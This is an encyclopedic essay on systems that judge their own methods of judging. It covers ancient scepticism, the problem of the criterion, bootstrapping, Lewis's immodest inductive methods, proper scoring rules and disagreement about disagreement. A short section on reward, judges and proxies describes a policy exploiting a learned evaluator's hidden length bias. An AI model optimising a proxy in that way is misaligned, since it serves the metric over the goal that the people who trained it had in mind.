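# Self-referential evaluation: how systems judge their own methods of judging

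## What it means to judge a method of judging

Self-referential evaluation happens when a system uses a scoring method to choose among options and also chooses, trains or revises that method. Examples include a club that votes on its own voting rule, a scientist who uses statistics to decide which statistical test to trust, and a program that plays a board game while adjusting the formula it uses to score positions. More recently, engineers have built language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) that grade answers, sometimes their own, and then learn from the grades. Philosophers described a version of the underlying problem about eighteen hundred years ago, and they still disagree about how to answer it.

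In this report, a candidate is anything being judged, such as a belief, a chess move, an answer, a program or a rule. An evaluator is anything that scores or ranks candidates, such as a method, a mathematical function, a person or a model. A meta-evaluator scores or ranks evaluators. A single system can fill more than one of these roles, and most of the problems arise when it does.

### Two examiners who each prefer themselves

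Two school examiners, A and B, are candidates for the single post of head examiner, whose duties include deciding who should hold that post. When the school asks them to mark each candidate out of ten, A gives herself 9 and B 4, while B gives himself 8 and A 3. Whichever of them already holds the post will go by their own marks and keep it. Both may be sincere, and both are consistent, but the result depends only on who held the post at the start.

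It's tempting to look for a fair way of combining the marks.

| | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|
| From A | 9 | 4 |
| From B | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The totals tie, and so do the margins, since each examiner gave themselves 5 points more than they gave the other. If the school throws out the marks the examiners gave themselves, A has 3 and B has 4, so B wins by a point. But B is the harsher marker, having given 11 points in all to A's 13. If the school corrects for this by comparing each remaining mark with the average of both marks its giver awarded, A and B are each 2.5 points below average, so they tie again. Adding up the marks, ignoring self-ratings and correcting for harshness are also methods of judging, and somebody has to choose one of them.

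A method is self-recommending if it ranks itself first or joint first when applied to a set of methods that includes itself. Both examiners have this property, so it can't settle the matter between them. But an examiner could lack it. If A had given herself 4 and B 9, she would have handed over the post.

Examiners can be compared by counting their correct verdicts instead of asking for opinions, but someone has to decide which verdicts are correct. Suppose examiners A and B each pass or fail the same 100 essays and agree on 70. If A marks the verdicts, A gets 100 right and B gets 70. If B marks them, the scores are reversed. A third examiner, C, might agree with A on 80 essays and with B on 60. A then scores well ahead of B, but that result is only as reliable as C's verdicts, which no one has checked.

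This is easier in some subjects. If A and B were weather forecasters, the school could wait a day and see whether it rained. Rain is an anchor, meaning a standard or source of evidence that the system being judged didn't produce and can't change. But someone still has to trust the rain gauge, and essays have no comparable anchor. When each evaluator must itself be evaluated before anyone trusts it, the resulting series of evaluations is called the regress of evaluation.

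### Where the regress can go

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook from the late second century, the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus describes where such a series can lead. He lists five "modes", stock arguments that the later sceptics used to bring people to suspend judgement. Two of them explain why a question is open, because people disagree and things appear differently to different observers. The other three deal with attempts to settle it.

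One way is for the school to declare A's standard correct and refuse to discuss it further. Sextus calls this the mode of hypothesis and objects that anyone who assumes the opposite deserves just as much belief. He adds that even a true assumption looks suspect when it is assumed and not proved, and that if it is false, everything built on it lacks support. And if assuming things helps at all, the school might as well assume its conclusion and skip the argument.

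Another way to defend a method of judging is to argue in a circle, using a second method to support the first and the first to support the second. Sextus gives the example of a dispute over whether to trust the senses or the intellect. Someone defends a claim of the senses by appealing to thought, and then, because people also dispute the conclusions of thought, defends thought by appealing to the senses. Neither can be accepted until the other has been, so Sextus suspends judgement about both.

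The series may also never end, with D examining C, E examining D, and so on. The objection is that the argument then has no starting point. A few philosophers, the infinitists, accept an endless chain of reasons, but their critics reply that no link in it ever gets adequate support. Real systems also have a practical problem, because they have limited resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* makes this point about sources of knowledge. We don't have infinitely many, so we eventually have to return to one we've already relied on. Similarly, a school has only so many examiners and a computer only so much memory, so in practice the system either stops somewhere or loops.

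Sextus saw that people who suspend judgement still have to act. He distinguishes a criterion for belief from a criterion for action. For action, the sceptics follow how things appear to them, along with custom, law and the training of their crafts, because "we cannot remain wholly inactive". Similarly, refusing to choose between evaluators in effect keeps the current one. If the school declines to judge between A and B, its essays still need marking, and whoever already holds the post will mark them.

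Sextus also tested the sceptics' own slogans. He pointed out that the formula "All things are false" applies to itself, and he compared the slogans to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they flush out. So an evaluator can fail by its own standard. The sceptics didn't mind, because they never claimed that their slogans were true. A system that has to act on its evaluator's scores can't accept such a failure as easily.

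### Verdicts first or methods first

The same handbook contains a closely related puzzle, the problem of the criterion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, contemporary philosophers discuss it mainly because of Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) explains it with an analogy borrowed from Descartes. We can easily sort a pile of apples into good and bad, because good apples have a certain look, feel and taste. We also need a method to sort good beliefs from bad ones. But methods of sorting beliefs can themselves be good or bad, so we need a method for choosing among them, and then another method for choosing that one.

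We need a good evaluator to find good verdicts, and we need good verdicts to find a good evaluator. This circle is traditionally called the diallelus, or wheel. Chisholm imagines how a sceptic would respond to the natural defence of science and common sense, that they have proved themselves by producing good beliefs. The sceptic asks why we needed the method if we can already tell which beliefs are good, and how we know the method works if we can't.

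Chisholm separates two questions, what we know and how to decide whether we know it, and sorts philosophers by which they answer first.

Methodists start with a method for judging beliefs. John Locke held that a belief is credible only if it bears the right relation to sense experience, and David Hume proposed burning every book in the library that failed this test. Chisholm objects that methodists begin with a very broad rule and can give no reason for it, although empiricists are supposed to proceed cautiously from one experience to the next. He also objects that Hume's rule, applied strictly, rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. It rules out belief in trees, houses and other people, and leaves only present sensations.

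Particularists start with verdicts about clear cases of knowledge and error, then look for rules that fit them. Chisholm favours this approach. G. E. Moore held up his hand, said he knew it was a hand, and rejected any theory that implied otherwise. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared Hume's followers to travellers on a fair-looking road that ends in a coal pit, where it takes no great judgement to know that one has gone wrong. The main objection to particularism is that its starting verdicts are unsupported. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a particularist who offers a reason for them must either rely on more unsupported verdicts or stop being a particularist.

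Sceptics hold that answering either question requires first answering the other, so we can answer neither. This too rests on an assumption, that there's no independent way to answer either question, which both of the other parties deny. Chisholm concludes that scepticism has no more to recommend it than its rivals and that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". His positive case for particularism is that we do know many things. As the philosopher Robert Amico complained, this just repeats the particularist's assumption. In 1988, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm went further and wrote that the problem has no solution. By then he recommended particularism as the best of some bad options, because it at least lets us build a theory of knowledge.

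Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (Pickavance, 2011) cuts it to two, scepticism and a view that Pickavance would have called particularism if that name had not already been taken. Others make it longer. For systems that revise their own standards, the most relevant addition is coherentism, in which one starts with some verdicts and some standards and corrects each against the other until they fit together. Changing scoring criteria during grading is a modern relative of this method. Coherentism seems sensible and is probably close to what careful people do, but its starting materials still take for granted what the sceptic denies. Andrew Cling, who defended a coherentist answer in 1994, had adopted a sceptical position by 2009. The procedure also doesn't ensure that A and B reach the same system, so each could arrive at a perfectly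 coherent one and go on preferring it.

Nicholas Rescher made explicit a goal that the other answers leave in the background. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, one judges a method by applying it and checking whether the results satisfy the goal. This narrows what judging a method means, but it also requires the goal to be available in a form one can check, which it isn't in several of the systems this subject covers.

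Even if neither the methodist, who starts from a general rule, nor the particularist, who starts from sample verdicts, can answer the sceptic, the difference between their errors matters in practice. A bad rule produces bad verdicts everywhere, and these are often strange enough to notice, as when Hume's empiricism implies that we don't know there are trees. Bad sample verdicts lead to a rule that agrees with them, so testing the rule on those samples won't reveal the mistake.

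### The fuel gauge that always passes

A driver wants to know whether her fuel gauge is reliable. She looks at the needle, believes that the tank holds what it shows, and writes down that the needle was right. She does this 50 times, and the gauge scores 50 out of 50. A gauge with its needle rusted in place at "full" would get the same score, so she can't use her record to tell a good gauge from a useless one. If she had checked the needle against a dipstick each time, the score might have been 43, and she would have learned how often the gauge was right.

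Epistemic circularity is supporting the reliability of a source with evidence that comes from that same source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. For some sources, we seem to have no independent check. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) examines sense perception. If you believe that there's a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking, but then I'm using my senses. Using a camera or another instrument doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to look at the photographs or read the dial. Alston thinks it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are in the same position, and he calls a source "basic" if every otherwise sound argument for its reliability has to rely on the source itself.

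Alston then defends some of these arguments. In his example, someone records a large sample of perceptual beliefs and whether each was true, finds that, say, 97 per cent were, and concludes that sense experience is reliable. This isn't logically circular, because the conclusion doesn't appear among the premises. The person making the argument does rely on the conclusion in practice, since he trusts his eyes while collecting the premises. But Alston denies that he must first have a justification for that trust. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on how things appear and there is no reason to doubt it. Then the premises are justified before anyone has asked whether sense experience is reliable, and ordinary induction from them can justify the conclusion.

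Alston defends this lenient principle with a regress argument of his own. Suppose the appearance of a tree isn't enough to justify my belief that a tree is there, and I also need a justified belief that such appearances are reliable. By the same reasoning, the appearance plus that belief shouldn't be enough either, and I'd need a further justified belief that the two together are reliable. At some point a condition has to help justify a belief simply because it holds, without anyone having verified that it does. Alston asks why we shouldn't allow this at the first step, with the appearance itself.

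Alston concedes that a circular track record can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will also doubt the premises. Nor can it give what he calls full reflective assurance, in which every premise used at any stage has its own argument. Anyone who tries to supply all those arguments soon has to use the reliability claim as a premise in its own defence, and that logical circularity is fatal. By 1993, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he had also conceded that the same defence is available for crystal-ball gazing, since its record will show that it's reliable if it is. A circular track record therefore doesn't help anyone separate the sources that deserve trust from those that don't.

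Others think that the fault goes deeper. The driver is a character of the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who introduced her in 2000 under the name of Roxanne. His target was reliabilism, the theory that (in the wording of Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*) a belief is justified just in case a reliable process formed it. In Vogel's version the gauge is in fact reliable, though Roxanne has no evidence about that either way. Now go through her steps:

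1. She reads the needle, and eyesight is reliable.
2. She believes that the tank holds what the needle shows, and by hypothesis that process is reliable too.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that on this occasion the gauge was right.
4. After many occasions she concludes by induction, also a reliable process, that the gauge is reliable.

Every step is acceptable under reliabilism, so the theory implies that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable without having checked it against anything. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. He considers it obviously illegitimate and concludes that a theory that permits it must be false. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so one can't explain the fault away by saying that Roxanne's argument would fail to persuade a doubter.

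In 2002, Stewart Cohen extended the charge to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, because all such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy. But requiring that we know about reliability first would return us to the problem of the criterion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. We couldn't trust any belief from a source until we had established that the source was reliable, which we couldn't do without already trusting some beliefs. That leaves a choice between knowledge that comes too easily and no knowledge at all. Most philosophers would surely choose the first, though not necessarily happily. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge inadequate, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that Alston's position has more serious drawbacks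 than he realised. Others, including Ernest Sosa and James Van Cleve, regard this kind of circularity as benign.

The dispute over what counts as knowledge may well stay open, but someone designing or inspecting a system usually needs to ask only whether the test could have come out badly. Roxanne's test of her gauge couldn't have, and the subtitle of Titelbaum's paper has a good name for this, "no-lose epistemology". Unlike the gauge, sense perception can fail a check on itself because one look can contradict another, which is presumably how a tally like Alston's could come out at 97 per cent and not at 100. A self-check that can fail provides some information, but it can't catch an error that affects every reading in the same way.

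### Reward, policy, judge and proxy

In a machine that learns, engineers call the part that produces actions or answers the policy, and something else scores what it produces. A chess program's policy takes a position and returns a move, and a chatbot's policy takes a question and returns text.

Reward is the number that training adjusts the policy to increase. The program tries something and receives a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a rule that a person can write in one line. The policy needn't represent the reward or why anyone chose it.

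For many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation or a tactful letter, nobody can write a rule for judging the result. Engineers instead collect examples of human judgements, such as pairs of letters marked with the one the reader preferred, and train a separate program, called a learned evaluator, to predict them. Its predictions can serve as the reward for a policy, including on letters that no human has read.

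A judge is a language model that evaluates a text or a record of actions. It returns a score or a preference, often using a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. The policy, the model being judged, is also a language model, so one model can do both jobs.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the goal. For example, a telephone helpline is meant to solve callers' problems, but it measures calls closed per hour. While staff ignore this figure, it may track the goal quite well. Once their pay depends on it, some will discover that they can raise it by hanging up on callers. Every reward above is a proxy to some degree, and a proxy can stop tracking the goal when a person or training process optimizes hard for it.

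A hidden goal is one that nobody has stated and that results from how an evaluator was made. Suppose teachers compare 10,000 pairs of essays, and an engineer trains an evaluator on their choices. The teachers wanted good essays, but when they were tired they leaned towards the longer one. The evaluator therefore scores longer essays somewhat higher, and a policy trained to score well on it will write long essays. Nobody chose this outcome, no line of code contains the word "length", and the teachers would sincerely deny caring about it. Inferring the goal from the evaluator's behaviour is difficult, because two evaluators can agree on all 10,000 pairs and still disagree about an essay unlike any in those pairs.

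Training on examples is close to particularism, since it starts with verdicts and fits a method to them. Writing the reward as a formula is close to methodism. The old objections to both largely still apply. The formula may be arbitrary and may reject obviously good things, and the examples may contain mistakes that the fitted evaluator reproduces.

### Four questions

Systems that judge their own methods of judging vary widely. Four questions help to compare them: what the system judges, what does the judging, what stays fixed during the process, and where the goal is located.

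Roxanne's gauge is a simple test case. The candidate is the gauge, considered as a source of information about the tank. She judges it with the same gauge, because every entry in her notebook depends on it. The amount of petrol in the tank doesn't depend on the needle and could have served as a fixed anchor, but it never enters her procedure, as it would if the engine stopped with the needle at half. In other systems the evaluator changes during the process, so a score of 8 in June may not mean what it meant in January. This is called evaluator drift. Roxanne's goal is to avoid running out of petrol, and she can consult that goal and notice that the notebook isn't helping. A learned evaluator has no equivalent. Its goal may exist only as a pattern in a few billion numbers, and the people who trained it may have to infer the goal from the scores.

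## Inductive methods that rank inductive methods

An inductive method is a rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. If 8 of the 10 balls drawn from an urn were red, the method gives a number for how confident to be that the next one will be red. Inductive methods can also be used to estimate how accurate an inductive method is, so anyone who has a method can use it to rank every method on a list, including the one they're using. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked whether such a ranking could help anyone choose a method.

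Different inductive methods rank inductive methods differently. Lewis compares this problem to a world in which *Consumer Reports*, *Consumer Bulletin* and their competitors all rank consumer magazines. The rankings are no use to a shopper who hasn't already decided which magazine to believe.

Lewis calls a method immodest if it ranks no rival above itself in estimated accuracy. He thinks immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method, and repeats a story about a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes". But he thinks a lack of immodesty is an excellent reason for distrust. Suppose you trust *Consumer Bulletin*, and it rates *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself not acceptable. If you believe the ratings, you should switch magazines, and if you don't, you never fully trusted *Consumer Bulletin*. The same goes for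 anyone who wants accuracy and relies on a method that ranks a rival higher, so immodesty is necessary for stable trust, though not sufficient.

How much this helps depends on how many methods pass. If they all do, the requirement rules out nothing.

### One survivor, and the wrong one

To count the survivors, Lewis took a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied in 1952. Each method in the family mixes the real sample with an imaginary one, in which all the possible kinds are equally common. The size of the imaginary sample is a number called λ (lambda). If there are *k* kinds of thing, and a sample of *s* things contains *sᵢ* of kind *i*, the probability that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is

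(*sᵢ* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

λ measures how cautiously the method learns. With λ = 0 there is no imaginary sample, and the method projects the observed proportion. With a very large λ the real sample hardly matters, and every kind keeps a probability near 1/*k*.

For accuracy, Lewis used one of Carnap's measures, the average squared error of a method's estimates of how common each kind is. He then worked out which value of λ a given method would rank first. Let *R* be the method's own estimate of the sum of the squared proportions of the kinds. *R* is 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/*k* if the kinds are equally common. The value that the method ranks first is

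λ′ = (1 − *R*) / (*R* − 1/*k*).

This makes sense at the extremes. Someone who thinks the world is nearly uniform should learn fast from a small sample, and someone who thinks the kinds are evenly spread should hardly change their estimates. Here is what the formula gives for a very large urn of red and blue balls, after drawing 8 reds and 2 blues.

| λ of the method in use | Its probability that the next ball is red | λ it ranks first |
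|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 2.46 | 0.74 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 83 |

Someone who starts with λ = 10 and repeatedly switches to the method that their current one ranks highest moves to 6.5, then to about 4.5, and eventually settles at 2.46. Someone who starts with λ = 1 rises to the same value. Lewis proved that for any complete description of a sample, exactly one method in Carnap's family is immodest. The methods' own rankings therefore seem to determine which of them to use.

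When the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the only method left is λ = 0. After a single red ball, this method gives a probability of 1 that the next ball is red. Even with no evidence, it gives a probability of 1 that any two things are of the same kind. It also passes its own test for a bad reason, since someone certain that the world is uniform will set *R* to 1, and the formula then gives λ′ = 0. Lewis thinks trusting this method would be clearly unreasonable.

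The other methods can fail by a tiny margin. In a universe of 100 things, with no evidence yet, the method with λ = 2 ranks λ = 1.94 first. The gap exists because the universe is finite, and it shrinks as the universe grows. But it still disqualifies λ = 2, and if someone keeps switching to the method ranked first, their λ falls all the way towards 0.

Taken at face value, the result means that for some evidence no method is acceptable. Lewis points out that this is worse than ordinary scepticism, since we would have good reason to reject every method rather than merely lack good reason to adopt any particular one. He refuses to drop the requirement of immodesty, and suggests either looking outside Carnap's family or changing the measure of accuracy. He prefers the second, partly because Carnap had borrowed the measure from ordinary statistical practice without arguing for it. In terms of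 the problem of the criterion, this is a particularist move, because Lewis is more confident that λ = 0 is unreasonable than he is in the measure that led to it.

Spielman's *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972) soon traced the result to the way Lewis had estimated accuracy. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes the proposed remedy, which is for estimates of accuracy to ignore how a method would do in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Spielman proved that, with this change, every method in Carnap's family is immodest on any evidence. The reckless λ = 0 is no longer the embarrassing sole survivor, but immodesty can't be used to choose a method because they all pass.

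### The scoring rule carries the goal

In Lewis's setting, the inductive methods being compared are also used to make the comparison. The person choosing among them holds fixed the list of methods, the evidence and the measure of accuracy. Only the measure of accuracy reflects what the person wants, and changing it can change which methods recommend themselves.

Suppose a forecaster believes there's a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow. She must announce a number, and she'll be penalised by the square of the distance between that number and the truth, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she announces 0.7, she expects a penalty of

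0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If she announces 0.9 instead, she expects

0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Her expected penalty for announcing *x* is 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)², which is smallest when she announces her actual degree of belief, 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest announcements minimize the expected penalty for every degree of belief. The squared penalty is proper, and forecasters call it the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950.

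If the penalty is the distance instead of its square, announcing 0.7 gives her an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while announcing 1 gives her 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She therefore expects a lower penalty if she claims to be certain of rain, even though she isn't.

| What she announces | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
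| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The forecaster and her evidence are the same in both columns. Under squared error she recommends her own practice of announcing what she believes, but under absolute error she recommends a rival who rounds every forecast to 0 or 1. If she takes Lewis's advice and trusts the rival instead, she becomes certain of rain. Her expected penalty for announcing 1 then drops to zero, and she has no reason to change her method again. The test of self-recommendation has pushed her from a sensible opinion to an extreme one, because the absolute penalty rewards naming the more likely outcome and gives no credit for saying how likely it is.

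Propriety also makes Spielman's result unsurprising. If a method's estimates come from its own probabilities, they minimise expected squared error under those probabilities, whatever further evidence comes in. So when the calculation includes only possibilities that the evidence has not ruled out, no rival should have a lower expected error.

Different proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so choosing a proper rule does not settle which forecaster is better. Suppose it rains on 9 days out of 10, and one forecaster announces a 0.999 probability of rain every day while another announces 0.6. The average squared penalty is about 0.10 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so the first does better. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, sets the penalty at minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. By that rule the first forecaster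 averages 0.69 and the second 0.55, because the first receives a penalty of almost 7 on the single dry day. Each forecaster would recommend their own announcements under either rule. Which of them did better depends on how much one minds a confident mistake, and someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic may mind it less than someone who runs a dam.

### Methods that thrive on failure

Counter-induction is the policy of expecting the past not to continue. A counter-inductor who has watched the sun rise on 10,000 mornings is confident that it won't rise tomorrow. He made the same forecast on each of those mornings and was wrong every time. This record doesn't trouble him, because by his method a long run of failures is a reason to expect success.

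An ordinary inductor whose last 10,000 predictions succeeded expects the next one to succeed too. A counter-inductor, who expects past patterns to reverse, would have failed in those same 10,000 cases and would therefore expect to succeed next time. Each method thus supports its own continued use on the basis of the same record.

Unlike the driver's check of her fuel gauge against itself, a counter-inductor's check of his own method can fail, but it fails in exactly the worlds where the method works. If the sun stopped rising and his forecasts began to come true, he would take his run of successes as a sign that the method was about to fail. Asking whether a test could have come out badly is therefore a useful first question, but it isn't enough, because the method may also have reversed which results count as bad.

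To choose between two learning programs, an engineer often trains both on part of the data and picks whichever makes fewer errors on the rest. This is the simplest form of cross-validation. David Wolpert, one of the originators of the "no free lunch" theorems about learning, compared it with anti-cross-validation, which picks whichever program makes more errors. He showed that under certain assumptions the two methods do equally well on average.

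In a small example, four boxes each hold a white or a black ball, so there are 16 possible arrangements. One program predicts that every later ball will match the ball in box 1, and the other predicts that every later ball will differ from it. We open box 1, use box 2 to choose between the programs, and then use the chosen program to predict boxes 3 and 4.

1. Suppose boxes 1 and 2 are both white. Cross-validation picks the matching program, which predicts white for boxes 3 and 4.
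2. Four of the 16 arrangements begin with two whites. In them, boxes 3 and 4 hold white and white, white and black, black and white, or black and black.
3. The predictions score 2, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1 out of 2.
4. Anti-cross-validation picks the other program, which predicts black twice and scores 0, 1, 1 and 2. That also averages 1.

The same thing happens whatever is in the first two boxes. Swapping each of the last two colours for its opposite turns any arrangement in which cross-validation wins into one in which it loses by the same amount.

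The equality holds only if we give every arrangement equal weight, score the programs only on boxes they haven't seen, and treat all mistakes alike. The opened boxes must also give no clue about the unopened ones except through their contents, so nobody may choose which boxes to open by peeking at the others. If we drop the equal weighting, the tie breaks. In the ten arrangements where at most one ball differs in colour from the rest, cross-validation averages 1.2 correct predictions and anti-cross-validation 0.8. In the six arrangements with two balls of each colour, the averages are 0.67 and 1.33.

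Critics of the theorem's practical importance reasonably object that nobody believes the equal weighting. That weighting is equivalent to using Carnap's method with an infinite λ, so no amount of evidence changes the probabilities for the next case. Anyone who learns from experience has already rejected it. But the theorem does show that the advantage of cross-validation comes from what the world is like. An engineer who relies on cross-validation is assuming that her problems resemble the ten arrangements more than the six.

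Her track record can't settle the bet. Suppose that over the last 50 projects cross-validation led to 100 errors and anti-cross-validation to 300. Applied to this record, cross-validation picks the procedure with fewer errors, which is cross-validation, and anti-cross-validation picks the one with more errors, which is anti-cross-validation. Each procedure selects itself, so even outside evidence this lopsided can't correct an evaluator that interprets it in reverse.

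### Yielding on the rule about yielding

The methods discussed so far do well by their own standards. A well-known problem in the philosophy of disagreement concerns a rule that many people find sensible but that seems to do badly by its own standards.

Suppose you and a friend have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, but disagree. A conciliatory view says that you should move at least some way towards your friend's opinion. Adam Elga, in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007), calls such views extremely natural. A conciliatory view runs into trouble when it is applied to itself. Many capable philosophers reject it, so by its own standard, anyone who holds it should become less confident in it.

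That may sound merely awkward, since a true view could be one that it's currently unreasonable to hold. But Elga thinks the problem is incoherence. His argument appears in full in the collection by Feldman and Warfield (2010), *Disagreement*, and borrows both from Lewis's consumer magazines and from the philosopher Hartry Field:

1. Method M prescribes belief state X for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow.
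2. Method N prescribes a different state, Y, for the same experience, and nobody can be in both.
3. M also says that anyone who sees lightning should drop M and follow N.
4. So for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, M prescribes X directly and Y by way of N.

No one can follow both pieces of advice. Since a view about disagreement is part of a person's overall inductive method, a view that requires its own rejection makes the whole method contradictory in the same way. Elga concludes that "Conciliatory views stand refuted."

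The problem remains if the rule calls for doubt instead of outright rejection. Suppose Ann is nearly certain that one should split the difference with an equal, and Bill, her equal, is nearly certain that one should never budge. Ann splits the difference over this and ends up half confident in each rule. The next day they disagree about the weather, with Ann at 0.9 for rain and Bill at 0.5. The splitting rule prescribes 0.7 and the stubborn rule 0.9. If Ann weights the two by her confidence, she settles on 0.8, but the splitting rule still prescribes 0.7. Brian Weatherson had independently raised a similar objection to the "equal weight" version of the view.

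Elga still recommends yielding in disagreements about ordinary matters, but he exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He argues that every method needs the same exemption, in answer to the apparent problem of special pleading. He calls a method fundamental if no other method governs or evaluates its use, and claims that a fundamental method must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. For example, if *Consumer Reports* had ranked itself first among consumer magazines for 28 years, a reader might complain that it applies strict standards to toasters but not to itself. The editors could reply that recommending a toaster means presenting that recommendation as a good one, which they can't do while saying that a magazine with contrary recommendations is better.

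The editors' reply is good, but it doesn't help the reader judge toasters. If consistency forces the magazine to rank itself first, a badly run magazine will do the same, so the ranking is not evidence of quality. Elga's argument in effect strengthens Lewis's claim that self-recommendation is necessary, and makes it clearer why so many bad methods recommend themselves. The argument doesn't establish which method to be dogmatic about, and a person who never yields to anyone automatically meets its requirement.

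In *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Blessenohl (2015) objects that Elga has justified only half of his position. People usually defend yielding by saying that an equal's disagreement is evidence that one has made a mistake, and that reasoning applies just as well when the subject is disagreement itself. So someone who accepts Elga's exemption must either explain why the usual argument doesn't apply there or find a new argument for yielding about everything else. Simply combining the usual argument with Elga's argument for the exemption gives an inconsistent justification.

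John Pittard tried to supply the missing explanation. Suppose Alice favours yielding and Bob, her equal, rejects it. If Alice moves to 0.5, her final number gives Bob's opinion equal weight. But she reached that number by reasoning from the rule of yielding, which Bob denies, so her reasoning gave his view no weight. If she stays put, she avoids relying on the disputed rule but ignores his number. Pittard sees no reason to prefer one kind of deference to the other, so a concern for deference gives Alice no reason to move in this case, although it does in all the others.

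The reply is ingenious, but Blessenohl doubts that the usual argument for yielding supports it, because that argument rests on what a disagreement is evidence for, not on showing equal respect at two levels. He also points out that if Bob has some doubts about the rule but doesn't reject it, Pittard's principle no longer justifies Alice in keeping full confidence. She has to yield a little, and partial yielding was enough to produce the incoherence.

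Others deny that the rule needs an exemption. Jonathan Matheson had proposed a modest revision, but Littlejohn (2014) replies that defenders of the conciliatory view should concede nothing to the objection. One way to resist it is to separate following a rule from believing that it's correct. A judge can apply a sentencing rule while being unsure that the rule is just, and Ann could go on splitting the difference about the weather while suspending judgement on whether splitting the difference is right. This removes the contradiction in her behaviour, but leaves her in the uncomfortable position of forming beliefs by a rule she doesn't believe in. David Christensen accepts some discomfort of this sort. Blessenohl reports that Christensen takes disagreements about disagreement to be cases where several correct ideals apply and nobody can satisfy them all.

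The dispute continues. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that a view with almost no hope of surviving its own test should be given up, and *More Hope for Conciliationism* lists self-undermining among the many charges that the view's defenders have to face.

Elga's definition of "fundamental" may be the most useful part of his argument for someone who intends to revise a method. M contradicts itself because it has two conflicting instructions and no rule for which takes priority. The contradiction disappears if we rewrite M as "prescribe X, unless you have seen lightning, in which case follow N", and M can then coherently hand over to N. But the clause that determines when to hand over now governs everything else, and M has no instruction for overruling it. A method can revise nearly all of itself this way, as long as something determines which instruction takes priority.

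### Examining a method with itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky's July 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* defends examining a method even though every examination has to use some method. He starts with the sunrise, which we expect tomorrow because we have seen it on thousands of days. If asked why the future should resemble the past, we may cite Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. If asked why we trust Occam's razor, we say that it has worked before, which brings back the question of why past success should matter.

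Yudkowsky's answer is to keep asking, using everything one has, including Occam's razor and induction, because a mind can only be examined with that same mind. He rejects the idea that the questions should stop at some assumption that nobody may examine. He also thinks that reflecting in this way differs from propping up a claim by repeating it, because the person is trying to find out how far to trust their own thinking and may well end up trusting it less.

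A forecaster can use her current way of learning from experience to correct part of that same method. Suppose her records show that it rained on only 70 of the 100 days on which she announced a 0.9 chance of rain. She concludes by induction that her 0.9s are too high and lowers them. She would not have made this correction if she had insisted on first proving that induction works.

The essay also discusses counter-inductors, imagined beings who expect whatever has happened most often to happen least in future. They defend this policy by saying that it has never worked for them before. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument of ours would persuade them, but he doesn't think an argument has to persuade every possible mind before we can reasonably rely on it. He says that the aim of reflection is to get things right, and that consistency tends to come as a by-product.

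This argument is a better defence of the practice than of its results. It explains why the forecaster should check her 0.9s with the tools she has, even though none of them is neutral, but it equally justifies the counter-inductor in doing the same. Both can examine themselves sincerely, and how well each ends up depends on where they began. Yudkowsky recognises this and asks why human minds should have begun anywhere good, given that most possible minds would settle on something false if they reflected until they were consistent. He replies that natural selection didn't pick our minds at random from the possible ones, but we know that only through induction.

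## Groups that choose their own voting rules and judges

Unlike an individual, a group that examines its own methods has to decide how to count its members' opinions. If the members vote on that, they need a rule for counting those votes too.

Suppose a club of 100 members adopts any proposal that gets at least 51 votes. Someone proposes raising the threshold to 67, and 60 members vote for it. The proposal passes, so the club has used its old rule to replace that rule. The other 40 members then propose going back to 51, but they now need 67 votes, so the new rule stays.

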